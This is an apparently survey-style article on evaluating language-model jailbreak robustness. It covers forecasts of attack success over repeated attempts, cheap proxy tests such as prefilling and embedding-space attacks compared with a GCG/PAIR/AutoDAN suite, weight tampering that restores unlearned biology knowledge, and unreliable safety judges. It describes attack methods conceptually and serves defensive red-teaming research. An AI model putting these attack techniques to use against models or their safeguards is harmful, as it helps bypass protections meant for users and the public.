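The values of α and β apply to only one combination of requests, attack, target and judge, so a tester who adds harder requests or moves to a new checkpoint has to estimate them again. The Beta distribution is also an assumption. In statistical checks by Feng and colleagues, it fitted nine of the twelve combinations acceptably. They suggest that the other three had too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

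A Beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed, although a safety filter may block some of them every time. If 10% of the requests in the earlier example can never succeed, the ASR@100 of 60% comes from the other 90%, a third of which have not succeeded after 100 attempts. With the same α, the forecast for ASR@1,000 falls from 84% to 78%, and ASR can never exceed 90% however many attempts are made. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case, but 100 attempts give little evidence for distinguishing a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

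Judge errors, by contrast, inflate the measured success rate, because false successes accumulate over 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues used the same automated judges to score the attempts behind both their forecasts and the "true" rates. Their results therefore show that SABER can predict the judged success rate after 1,000 attempts, but they don't show how many of those successes a person would accept.

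*Escaping Alignment* shows how much the choice of judge can change a forecast. One judge flagged 4.4% of replies from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as unsafe, while HarmBench's judge flagged 0.3% of the same replies. In a blind check, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. The estimated number of attempts needed to expect a success on even the hardest of 400 requests was about 100 with the first judge and about 20,000 with HarmBench's.

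### Straight lines and longer forecasts

SABER grew out of a pattern that Hughes and colleagues found in 2024. The ASR of Best-of-N, their name for the attack with random changes, roughly followed the formula −log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*). This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so they fitted one to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text and 4.6 for text, images and audio together. The forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final ASR was high.

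The formula is nearly the same as SABER's when the ASR is close to 100%, because −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR there, but the two differ more at lower ASRs. At an ASR of 41%, which Best-of-N reached on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 100 attempts, −log(ASR) is 0.89 and 1 − ASR is 0.59. The errors of 4.4 and 1.66 points both come from forecasts for ten times as many attempts as were sampled, but the models, attacks and starting number of attempts were different, so comparing the errors doesn't measure how much better SABER is.

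Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the straight-line method. The points on the line are not independent, because they come from the same replies, and some are much more precise than others. An ordinary line fit ignores both facts. The curve may also start to follow a power law only after more attempts than the tester made. Some models may not follow a power law at all. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* reports that the chat version of Llama 3 8B had too few very hard requests to produce one.

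*Escaping Alignment* goes further and argues that no fixed exponent is right. Its experiments used 10,000 random variations of each of 400 requests, mostly made by adding noise to the vectors that represent the words. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The paper's model replaces the Beta distribution with a log-normal one, which has fewer extremely hard requests, so the share of unbroken requests falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale.

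Both models used data from up to 100 variations to forecast the results of up to 10,000. The log-normal model's estimate of the share left unbroken was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model's estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one version of Qwen2.5 and 1.9 on another. On the smaller version, the two forecasting models were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. SABER's forecasts may therefore be sound when they extrapolate tenfold but not a hundredfold. A rising exponent could also explain why SABER's forecasts tend to err on the low side, although Feng and colleagues leave the cause open.

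Any forecast for a fixed set of requests eventually depends on the few hardest ones. Other researchers have reported that the power law gives way to an exponential at high *N*. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the size of the test set, because once only the hardest request is left, the whole set follows that request's exponential curve. The change came later with larger subsets of the paper's requests, which supports this explanation.

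### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may also want to predict how dangerous the worst of a million different queries will be after testing only 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts the success probability of that worst query, which is the highest of the million. SABER can't be used for this because it depends on the requests with the lowest success probabilities.

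Jones and colleagues start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line at the high end. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

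In practice, −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of 1% and the worst in 1,000 has 3%, the values of −log *p* are 4.61 and 3.51, a ratio of 0.76. Multiplying 3.51 by 0.76 gives 2.67, or 7%, for the worst query in 10,000, and multiplying by 0.76 again gives 13% for the worst in 100,000.

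The main tests used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. This is a wide margin, since a forecast 1% chance of a harmful reply could mean a true chance of 10%, but the forecast can still indicate a problem that didn't appear in any test reply.

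Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass and no judge. This misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50%. Repeated sampling takes much more compute, although a tester could reduce this by dropping queries that look unlikely to have one of the ten highest probabilities.

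The method assumes queries after release come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test adversaries who change their queries in response to the model, so the forecasts share SABER's main weakness.

They also used the forecasts to decide whether to use a fixed amount of attack compute on many queries from a small-compute attacker model or on fewer queries from one that needed 10 to 100 times as much compute per query. Over 223 settings, choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options' true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

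## Three cheap tests compared with a six-attack suite

Forecasts such as SABER's still require running the attack, only fewer times. A tester would save much more compute by skipping the attack and predicting its result from a quicker test. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tried this with three quick tests in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. They ran these tests and a suite of six attacks on 33 open models, then checked how well the results agreed.

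### The attack suite

Beyer and colleagues built the suite to imitate a strong attacker with plenty of computing time. For each harmful request, the six attacks produced 727 prompts between them:

| Attack | Method | Prompts per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Token changes guided by gradients | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | A model trained on prompts that GCG had found | 200 |
| Human jailbreaks | Ready-made templates from HarmBench | 112 |
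| AutoDAN | Genetic search over whole prompts | 100 |
| BEAST | Fast search that adds tokens one at a time | 40 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a second model | 25 |

GCG and BEAST normally submit only their final prompt. Here the target also answered the prompts from intermediate steps, which makes the attacks stronger but slower. The target gave one greedy reply to each prompt, and a request counted as broken if any of its 727 replies was harmful. Testing 300 AdvBench requests on 33 models took about 7.2 million attempts.

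A reply counted as harmful only if both HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, flagged it. A strict rule makes sense with so many attempts. Even if only 1 in 1,000 harmless replies were wrongly counted as harmful, and these errors were independent, a request with 727 harmless replies would have a 52% chance of counting as broken.

### What each cheap test measures

Direct prompting sends the request unmodified and judges one greedy reply. It measures how reliably a model refuses when nobody is trying to trick it. The suite measures something different, but the two results could plausibly be correlated. If a model sometimes complies with a plain request, its refusals of similar requests are probably fragile, and a small change of wording may get past them.

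For the prefilling test, Beyer and colleagues started each reply with the compliant opening that the dataset supplies for the request. A model generates each token based on the request and the reply so far, and safety training often makes a refusal likely only at the very start. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) explain in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that a refusal becomes much less likely once the reply already implies compliance. Prefilling tests whether a model can still refuse after it has begun to comply. Anyone who runs an open model can prefill its replies, and some commercial services have allowed it too.

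GCG and several other searches aim to make the target model write the same kind of opening that prefilling supplies. Prefilling tests what the model does after that opening, but doesn't measure how hard it is to make the model write it. A model that almost never starts to comply, but never stops once it has started, would do badly under prefilling and well against GCG.

The embedding-space test searches over vectors, the long lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. It changes these vectors directly, and they don't have to match real tokens. A search over text can use only the vectors of real tokens, so it has to choose among tens of thousands of options at every position. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes this as a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions.

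In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) leave the model's weights unchanged and add a few vectors to the request. At each step, they calculate how changing each vector would affect the probability of a compliant opening, and move all the vectors slightly in the direction that raises it. One step takes about as much computation as three forward passes. A GCG step with the default 512 candidates takes as much as 515, or about 170 times more.

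The finished vectors generally don't correspond to any text, so nobody could type them into a chat service. They show how easily the model would comply if an attacker had complete control over its input. That much control can be a problem for a proxy test. On the four models that Schwinn and colleagues attacked, at least 99.4% of requests succeeded at some point during the search, and a test that breaks everything cannot rank models. (They counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase, which is a loose standard. They also used the attack to recover information that models had supposedly unlearned.)

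A tester can weaken the embedding-space attack by allowing fewer steps or by limiting how far each vector may move. The appendix to the *Fast Proxies* study lists settings for direct prompting and prefilling but not for the embedding-space test, which makes that test harder to repeat.

### Run times and totals

Beyer and colleagues give average times per request on one H100. The other columns follow from them:

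| Test | Seconds per request | One model, 300 requests | 33 models | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack suite | 1,731 | 144 GPU-hours | 4,760 GPU-hours | |
| Embedding-space test | about 5 | 25 minutes | 13.75 GPU-hours | 350-fold |
| Prefilling | about 1 | 5 minutes | 2.75 GPU-hours | 1,700-fold |
| Direct prompting | about 1 | 5 minutes | 2.75 GPU-hours | 1,700-fold |

The suite would take almost 25 days to run on eight H100s. The abstract gives the saving as three orders of magnitude, which is right for direct prompting and prefilling but too high for the embedding-space test.

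Part of the speedup comes from batching. The three tests process many requests at once, and each time in the table is the total divided by the number of requests. Beyer and colleagues do not mention batching requests for the suite, although some of its attacks process their own candidates in parallel. If an unbatched reply takes 3 seconds, as in the earlier example of a testing programme, direct prompting is about 580 times as fast as the suite. The larger figure, which includes batching, is reasonable for an evaluator with 300 requests but not for someone testing only one.

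### Ranking models from different families

The main comparison covers models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Qwen families. Of the three tests, direct prompting produced the ranking closest to the suite's, with an r_s of 0.94 and a tau of 0.83. If there are no ties, that tau means the two put about 92% of model pairs in the same order.

One of the other two tests had an r_s of 0.90 and a tau of 0.73, which means about 87% of pairs were in the same order. The other had an r_s of 0.79 and a tau of 0.61, or about 81% of pairs. This second test is probably prefilling, which Beyer and colleagues conclude is generally the weakest of the three.

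Surprisingly, direct prompting ranked the models best, even though its ASR was generally below 5%, except on models that the suite broke almost completely. Prefilling and the embedding-space test often had much higher ASRs, closer to what an attacker could achieve, but they ranked the models less accurately.

A test can have a high rank correlation with the full suite and still order similar models badly. If 24 models fall into four groups of six, from weak to robust, a test that sorts the groups correctly but orders the models within each group at random would have an average r_s of 0.94 and a tau of 0.78. With three groups of eight, the averages would be 0.89 and 0.70, close to the second-best test in the study. The study's models range from those with little safety training to those trained specifically to resist attacks, so some of the agreement probably comes from these large differences.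 A developer choosing between two similar models shouldn't expect a proxy test to pick the right one 92% of the time.

### Versions of one model

Developers often train published models further, which can strengthen or weaken their refusals. Beyer and colleagues compared several versions of Llama 3 8B, including the standard chat model, versions trained to resist attacks, and versions trained to be more capable. Direct prompting again ranked them at least as well as the other two tests did. But its Pearson correlation (r_p) was only 0.62, lower than for the other two tests, because several models had a direct ASR close to zero.

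The researchers also tested whether the proxies could track a model during safety training. They trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's output when it starts to produce harmful content, and saved checkpoints along the way. The suite's ASR generally rose and fell with the ASR on all three proxy tests. The paper contradicts itself on how much better direct prompting tracked the suite than the other two tests did. The text says its rank correlations were significantly higher, but the caption of the corresponding figure describes all the correlations as similar.

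The appendix lists nine circuit-breaker checkpoints, from 1 to 1,000 training steps. Running the suite on all nine takes about 1,300 GPU-hours, compared with 45 minutes for direct prompting. A proxy would be most useful here, since a developer could use it to test every checkpoint and run the suite only on the most promising ones.

However, the evidence for this use is weaker than the correlations suggest. Safety training is supposed to lower both the direct ASR and the suite's ASR. If both fall steadily, the number of training steps predicts the order of the checkpoints just as well and takes no GPU time. A proxy is useful if it detects something the step count can't, such as the point where more training stops helping or starts to do harm. High correlations during a steady decline don't show that a proxy can detect such changes.

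A second experiment compared only four checkpoints from continuous adversarial training, which trains the model against embedding-space attacks. All three proxies correlated highly with the suite, but a random ranking of four checkpoints would match the suite's ranking exactly one time in 24. Because the embedding-space test resembles the attacks used in this training, it might overstate how much the model has improved against other attacks. Four checkpoints are too few to tell whether it does.

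Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest ASR is also risky because a model that refuses everything would score best. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) recommend testing at the same time whether the model refuses harmless requests. This test also needs only one reply per request, so it would add little to the proxy's run time.

### The two correlations in the abstract

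The abstract of *Fast Proxies* reports that direct prompting and embedding-space attacks predict the suite's results well, with an r_p of 0.87 and an r_s of 0.94. The two numbers come from different tests, which the abstract doesn't make clear. The r_s of 0.94 is for direct prompting across model families. Direct prompting had a small r_p in that comparison, so the 0.87 must come from another test, presumably the embedding-space one.

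The version presented at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has nearly the same abstract, but Beyer and colleagues give slightly different numbers, an r_p of 0.86 and an r_s of 0.97, without explaining the change. The rise in r_s from 0.94 to 0.97 halves the disagreement between the two orderings, because the difference between r_s and 1 is proportional to the sum of the squared differences in rank.

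Neither version's abstract gives a margin of error. For 24 independent models, an r_s of 0.94 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.86 to 0.97. Many of the models are closely related, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Direct prompting's lead over the second-best test (0.94 against 0.90) could also be partly due to chance.

### Ranking and estimating

Direct prompting suits a developer who only needs to rank several checkpoints. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to estimate how often attacks would succeed. Direct prompting is a poor way to estimate this, because models with a direct ASR of 1% could have very different results on the suite.

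The other two tests fitted the suite's ASR better, but even with an r_p of 0.87, predictions can have large errors. The square of 0.87 is 0.76, so a straight line accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between models, and the typical error is about half the standard deviation of the suite's ASRs. If that standard deviation were 30 percentage points, the predictions would typically be off by about 15 points. With direct prompting's r_p of 0.62 for the Llama 3 models, the same calculation gives about 24 points.

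A tester also has to run the suite on some models before fitting the line, which would take about 1,440 GPU-hours for ten models. The line might need refitting for new kinds of models and certainly would for a stronger suite, since the same proxy result would then correspond to a higher ASR. A proxy therefore gives the full saving only when it is used to rank models. When it is used to estimate ASR, the compute spent on the suite is spread over all the models tested later, which is worthwhile only if the relationship between the proxy result and ASR stays the same.

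### Why direct prompting needs at least 50 requests

Beyer and colleagues recalculated the correlations with fewer requests. The embedding-space test best predicted the six-attack suite's ranking of the models with fewer than 50 requests, and direct prompting did with 50 or more. The embedding-space test and prefilling had higher Pearson correlations than direct prompting at any number of requests.

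Direct prompting does badly on small samples because robust models comply with so few plain requests that they often comply with none in a short test. If a model's true compliance rate is *p*, the chance that it complies with none of *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is 5.8% for 50 requests, 3.0% for 100 and 1.0% for 300. So a model that complies with none of 50 requests could still have a true rate of nearly 6%. Most models in the study had direct ASRs below 5%, so a zero on a 50-request test is little help in comparing them.

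For example, suppose one model complies with 1% of plain requests and another with 3%. With 50 requests, the second model complies with more of them in only 62% of tests. The two tie in 26%, often at zero, and the first complies with more in 12%. With 300 requests, the test ranks the models correctly about 95% of the time.

This calculation treats the requests as independent, but *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* notes that AdvBench's requests are short and very repetitive. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse others with similar wording, so 300 of these requests contain less information than 300 varied ones.

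Even a larger set of requests can leave models almost tied. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports the share of unsafe replies from eight models under direct prompting with AdvBench. It was 0% for Qwen-7B-Chat and 0.2% for both Llama 2 7B and Pangu-Embedded-7B. AdvBench has 520 requests, so 0.2% is one reply, and a single misjudgment could change the order of these three models. The difference from DeepSeek-7B-Chat was much clearer, as 45.2% of its replies were unsafe.

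Beyer and colleagues expect direct prompting to need more requests as models become more robust. If a model complies with 1 plain request in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At one second each, that takes 50 minutes, which is less than the suite takes for two requests. Finding 3,000 suitable requests would be harder than running them, since most public sets have between 100 and 500.

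Repeated sampling is another way to detect rare failures. The *Fast Proxies* study used only greedy replies, so it doesn't show whether a direct test with 10 or 100 replies per request would rank models better. Such a test would take far less time than the suite.

### Related models

The models in the study are small and closely related. The appendix names 24, and the other nine presumably come from the 12 extra checkpoints of Llama 3 8B that Beyer and colleagues trained. On that count, 17 of the 33 belong to the Llama 3 series, and another six derive from Mistral 7B. Nearly all have fewer than 10 billion parameters. (The paper puts them all in that class, but Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo are larger.)

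Versions of one model share most of their training, so many of the differences in their robustness may come from the amount and kind of safety training each had. If so, a proxy only has to detect that difference to rank them well. Models from separate developers can differ in more ways, such as which prompts their safety training covered. The comparison across families is therefore a better test of a proxy, but it includes only one named model each from Gemma 2 and Qwen.

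### Limits of the suite

The suite's own ranking is uncertain too. On 300 requests, an ASR of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 56%. Small software details can affect the ASR as much as chance does. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* compared several reasonable ways of running GCG on Llama 3.1 8B. Changes to the conversation format, the numerical precision and the tokens allowed in the search moved the ASR between 71% and 85%, where a success at any step counted. Leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%.

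Saturation makes the ranking of the weakest models less reliable. If the suite succeeds on 297 of 300 requests with one model and 299 with another, their order depends on only two requests. This matters little to a tester who only wants to avoid very weak models, but the suite can't show which of them would take more effort to break. Recording the compute needed for each success, as in *Risk Under Pressure*, would capture some of that difference.

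None of the six attacks is designed around a particular model's defences. PAIR responds to the target's replies and GCG follows its gradients, but an expert who knows how a developer trained a model can design a new attack around that training. *Fast Proxies* acknowledges in its introduction that reliable testing with strong attacks still takes a lot of this manual work. The results therefore show that proxy tests can predict the outcome of standard attacks, but not necessarily what a skilled attacker could do.

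R2D2, one of the models in the study, is a version of Zephyr 7B that its developers trained to resist GCG. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, it also resists other attacks that aim for the same opening words, but PAIR still works on it. R2D2 would have looked much safer in a suite without PAIR, and a future attack could change the position of other models in the same way.

The attacks may also work better on some targets than others. AmpleGCG, which supplied 200 of the 727 prompts, was trained on prompts that GCG had found on Llama 2 7B, so it may work best on that model and related ones. PAIR used an old model, Vicuna 13B, as its attacker. Jailbreak-Zero became much weaker when Vicuna 13B replaced a newer model.

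### Shared judges

The proxies and the suite used the same pair of judges, so judging errors could inflate the agreement between them. If the judges tend to mislabel one model's style of reply as harmful, both its direct ASR and its suite ASR go up. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* compared HarmBench's judge with another judge on more than 5 million replies. The gap between the two judges' ASRs varied widely, even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

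*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested both judges from the *Fast Proxies* study, along with two others, against human labels. A fifth judge had already flagged all the replies as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's judge was right on only 45% of the direct-prompting replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The judges would do much better on an ordinary mixture of replies, but the replies that look harmful determine the ASR.

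Requiring two judges to agree removes some false successes, but perhaps fewer than expected. In the same audit, the judges were almost unanimous on some requests and still mostly wrong. When direct prompting finds only 3 to 15 successes in 300 requests, a few shared mistakes can move a model several places in the ranking. A person could check those few replies in minutes, but checking the suite's successes would take far longer because each request can have hundreds of flagged replies.

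### Newer and larger models

No one appears to have repeated the full comparison on newer or larger models. Beyer and colleagues call for validation with other attacks and model sizes. More recent studies that include parts of the comparison suggest that it is now hard to tell models apart with either the cheap tests or the suites.

Struppek and colleagues ran prefilling tests on 50 open models from six providers, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. They used 23 kinds of prefill with five variants of each, and counted an attempt as a success only if two judges agreed. When one success in the 115 attempts was enough, nearly all the models had an ASR close to 100%. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family. ASRs differed more between models when only the best single kind of prefill counted, at 74% on GLM-4.7 and over 90% on several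 others. A proxy test with one prefill might therefore still rank these models, but the study included no attack suite to compare it with.

Reasoning models create another difficulty because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Struppek and colleagues found that some of these models resisted generic prefills but not ones adapted to their own format. A standard prefilling test would make such a model look safer than it is. Adapting the prefill to each model would fix that, but the results would then depend partly on the skill of the person adapting it.

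*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. With direct prompting and greedy decoding, all four models had an ASR of 0% on 100 requests, so the direct test could not rank them. With 18 templates and repeated sampling, three models reached 100% and Llama 3.1 8B reached 76.7%, so the templates only separated Llama from the rest.

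Kapoor and colleagues broke the tie by adding up the probabilities of the most likely short continuations that a judge considered harmful, instead of counting replies. For the unmodified requests, the average total was 0.211 for Mistral 7B and 0.004 or less for the other three. This makes Mistral look by far the weakest, but with the templates its total was 0.78, lower than the 0.91 for both Qwen models.

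## Other cheap predictors of attack success

Direct prompting shows little about a model that refuses almost every plain request. A tester with access to the weights can instead weaken the model's defences by changing those weights or the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), then measure how much unwanted behaviour returns. Che and colleagues call this model tampering and compare it to testing a building under heavier loads than it should ever have to carry.

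Anyone who downloads an open model can tamper with it, so tampering tests directly measure a real risk. Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering results predict the success of attacks that change only the input. If so, a developer could use them to estimate a model's weakness to future attacks, even if the public can only use the model through a chat service.

### 65 models trained to forget

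The main experiment measures how well attacks recover forgotten knowledge, not how well they overcome refusals. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to train Llama 3 8B to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised a model's score on a multiple-choice test, where guessing gets about 25%. The original model scored 70%, and the best checkpoint from each method scored between 24% and 32%.

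Five of the 11 attacks change the input, and the other six tamper with the model:

| Attack | What it changes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Input | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | Input | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | Input | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | Input | 630 | 0 |
| Hand-written prompt | Input | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding-space attack | Activations | 600 | 600 |
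| Latent-space attack | Activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | Weights | 224 | 0 |
| Benign fine-tuning | Weights | 1–16 | 1–16 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Weights | 1–16 | 1–16 |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | 1–16 | 1–16 |

AutoPrompt is an older gradient-guided search over tokens. The latent-space attack works like the embedding-space attack but changes activations deeper in the model. Pruning deletes the weights that affect the output least. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights a little further on biology texts, while LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary encyclopedia text.

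These are totals for a whole attack, not for one request, because each attack looked for a single change that would work on every question. They also make fine-tuning look cheaper than it is, since each of its passes covers a whole batch of texts. A 16-step run can process about 65,000 tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, so the run needs about 3,100 TFLOPs. If GCG's passes average 100 tokens, GCG needs 8,200 to 41,000 TFLOPs, or roughly 3 to 13 times as much. The pass counts suggest a factor of at least 320. (The paper's appendix also lists some fine-tuning runs of 25 and 50 steps, more than the 16 in the table.)

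### Predicting a rate or setting a cautious limit

If a developer uses a proxy test to predict how often attacks will succeed, errors in either direction matter. If the developer instead wants a cautious upper estimate, a success rate that real attacks are unlikely to exceed, only underestimates count as failures, although an estimate close to 100% for every model is not much use.

Pruning, benign fine-tuning and the two attacks on activations correlated with the success of the input attacks, so they may be useful for predicting the success rate of those attacks. Fine-tuning on biology texts worked better as an upper estimate. The stronger of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

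However, the input attacks were fairly weak. GCG ran for only 10 to 50 steps instead of its usual 500, and it searched for a single string of tokens to use on all the questions. A longer, separate search for each question might have exceeded the fine-tuning results more often.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supplied another, unpublished input attack. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Pruning and benign fine-tuning still had some predictive value, though the correlations were weaker than before. When Che and colleagues switched to the institute's biology test, tampering results from the original test predicted little, so a tester who changes the task probably has to repeat the tampering.

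The upper estimates were also very loose. The best checkpoint from circuit-breaker training, one of the unlearning methods, scored 26% before any attack, 28% after the best input attack and 66% after the best tampering attack. Across the best checkpoints from all eight methods, the gap between the two kinds of attack ranged from 7 to 40 points. The checkpoints' rankings after tampering and after input attacks were barely correlated (r_s is about −0.16), so a developer choosing a checkpoint on tampering results alone could easily pick one of the weaker ones against input attacks.

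The estimate is also not a guaranteed maximum. On the original Llama model, which had not gone through unlearning, the best input attack raised the score to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%.

### What tampering adds to other attacks

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks help an evaluator who already has some input attacks. They fitted linear regressions that predict the highest success rate of any input attack from the results of a few other attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.77 using only input attacks and 0.83 when tampering attacks could be included. The share of variation explained therefore rose from 59% to 69%, and the typical error fell by about an eighth.

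Some of this gain may come from having more sets of predictors to choose from. The figures are for the best set, and the five input attacks form only 5 sets of four. Adding the six tampering attacks makes 330 sets, so one is more likely to predict well by chance. Che and colleagues checked each regression on unlearning methods left out of the fit, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

They argue that the experiment understates the value of tampering. GCG and AutoPrompt, the two strongest input attacks, resemble each other, so one predicts the other well. A new kind of attack might not resemble any attack in the test suite. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of input attacks, as opposed to the highest.

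### How many different weaknesses there are

Attacks can predict one another only if their results vary together. Che and colleagues examined this with principal component analysis, which looks for a few scores per model that approximately reproduce its results on all the attacks. Three scores explained 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks. If robustness has so few dimensions, a tester could replace a long suite with a few attacks that cover them.

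The result is of limited help for input attacks. Their success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so the five attacks partly measured the same thing. Fine-tuning raised test scores much more than the input attacks did, and the analysis as described does not put the attacks on a common scale. Fine-tuning therefore probably accounts for most of the variation, and the 11% that the components do not explain could include much of the difference between models under input attacks.

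The 65 models are also closely related. They all come from Llama 3 8B, and 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs. Models from different developers might differ in ways that three components would not capture.

### The jailbreak experiment

Che and colleagues then repeated the analysis with jailbreaks, using nine published versions of Llama 3 8B. This test is more relevant to whether a proxy can replace an attack suite, but the sample is much smaller. Three components explained 96% of the variation, which is unsurprising because nine models allow at most eight components. They found no reliable correlation between tampering and the five input attacks, but with only nine models they could have missed even a fairly strong one.

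Fine-tuning still gave a cautious estimate for eight of the nine models. The exception had already been trained to comply with everything, so it had little resistance left to remove.

Tampering results correlated well with the success of Cascade, an unpublished multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs, but generally did not exceed it. Tampering was therefore a reasonable way to predict which models were weaker against Cascade, but a poor way to set an upper limit on the attack's success. The pattern was the reverse for the five ordinary input attacks.

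Stronger tampering would raise the limit, but at some point it breaks every model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models, five of which had extra defences. It tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered a general knowledge score by no more than 10%. Every model's worst result was above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. That is a realistic warning to anyone releasing weights, but the models are hard to tell apart when all their scores fall between 0.74 and 1.

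The test takes a lot of computation too, since 21 models, nine attacks and 40 configurations make 7,560 runs. Hossain and colleagues also report each model's average over the malicious attacks, which partly reflects how much searching an attacker would need to do. That average may be more useful for ranking models, though they did not compare it with the success of ordinary jailbreaks.

### Scoring robustness without an attack

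Tampering needs access to the weights and some training or optimisation on each new model. *GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026) proposes a measure that requires no attack. A generative model writes synthetic test texts based on existing datasets, and the target's responses receive refusal scores. The measure is the margin in these scores, which indicates how firmly the model refuses, not just whether it does. This could separate models that tie at 0% under direct prompting.

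Li and colleagues tested eight models on five aspects of trustworthiness, including safety and misuse. They report that their ranking is consistent with the attack-based one in TrustLLM, an earlier benchmark, but their abstract gives no correlation coefficient. With only eight models, a few very weak or very strong ones could also produce most of the agreement.

They also present the score as a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee about how a model behaves under attack. Such guarantees normally cover only changes to the input up to a certain size. A jailbreak can rewrite the whole request, so the guarantee may not cover it.

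The method is 5 to 8 times as fast as conventional evaluation. Direct prompting gives a much larger speed-up, 1,700-fold, but against a different baseline. If the 5- to 8-fold speed-up applied to the six-attack suite, testing one model would still take 18 to 29 GPU-hours. A 2024 version of *GRE Score* gave the same speed-up, so the figure does not reflect newer, faster evaluation software.

### Prediction from models that behave alike

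A tester who has already evaluated many models can use the results to predict the next model's ASR. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) send a new model a few prompts that the earlier models have already answered. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector, with similar replies getting similar vectors. The method uses the distances between models' vectors to place all the models on a map, which has eight dimensions by default. It then predicts the new model's ASR from its position on the map and the known ASRs of the other models.

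Helm and colleagues collected replies from 82 models, made by 24 providers, to 2,622 fixed attack prompts. They used 79 of the models for prediction, splitting them at random 200 times into 50 with known results and 29 to predict. One task was to find the most vulnerable quarter of models. They scored it by AUPRC, which is roughly the share of flagged models that belong in that quarter, averaged over stricter and looser rules for flagging. Random guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect method 1. Combining the map with the observed success rate on the probes scored 0.84 with 10 probes and 0.94 with 50.

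The map contributes little to the 0.94. The probes are mostly attack prompts, so 50 of them already give the tester a decent direct estimate of the ASR. Adding the map reduced the average error by only 0.3 percentage points with 50 probes, compared with 5.2 points with 5 probes, so it mainly helps when the tester can send very few prompts.

With 10 or more probes, a simpler statistical method called a Rasch model did better than the map alone. It estimates how hard each prompt is to refuse and how susceptible each model is. Combining the Rasch model with the map and the observed success rate worked best. With 5 probes, the combination had an average error of 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

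Harmless probes produced a map about as informative as one from a typical category of harmful probes, so they could be useful to an outside tester who does not want to risk an account suspension.

Prediction was harder among versions of one model. Helm and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts, and its ASR ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the prompt alone. The combined method scored 0.73 with 10 probes and 0.86 with 50. A developer comparing checkpoints would probably get results closer to these than to those for unrelated models.

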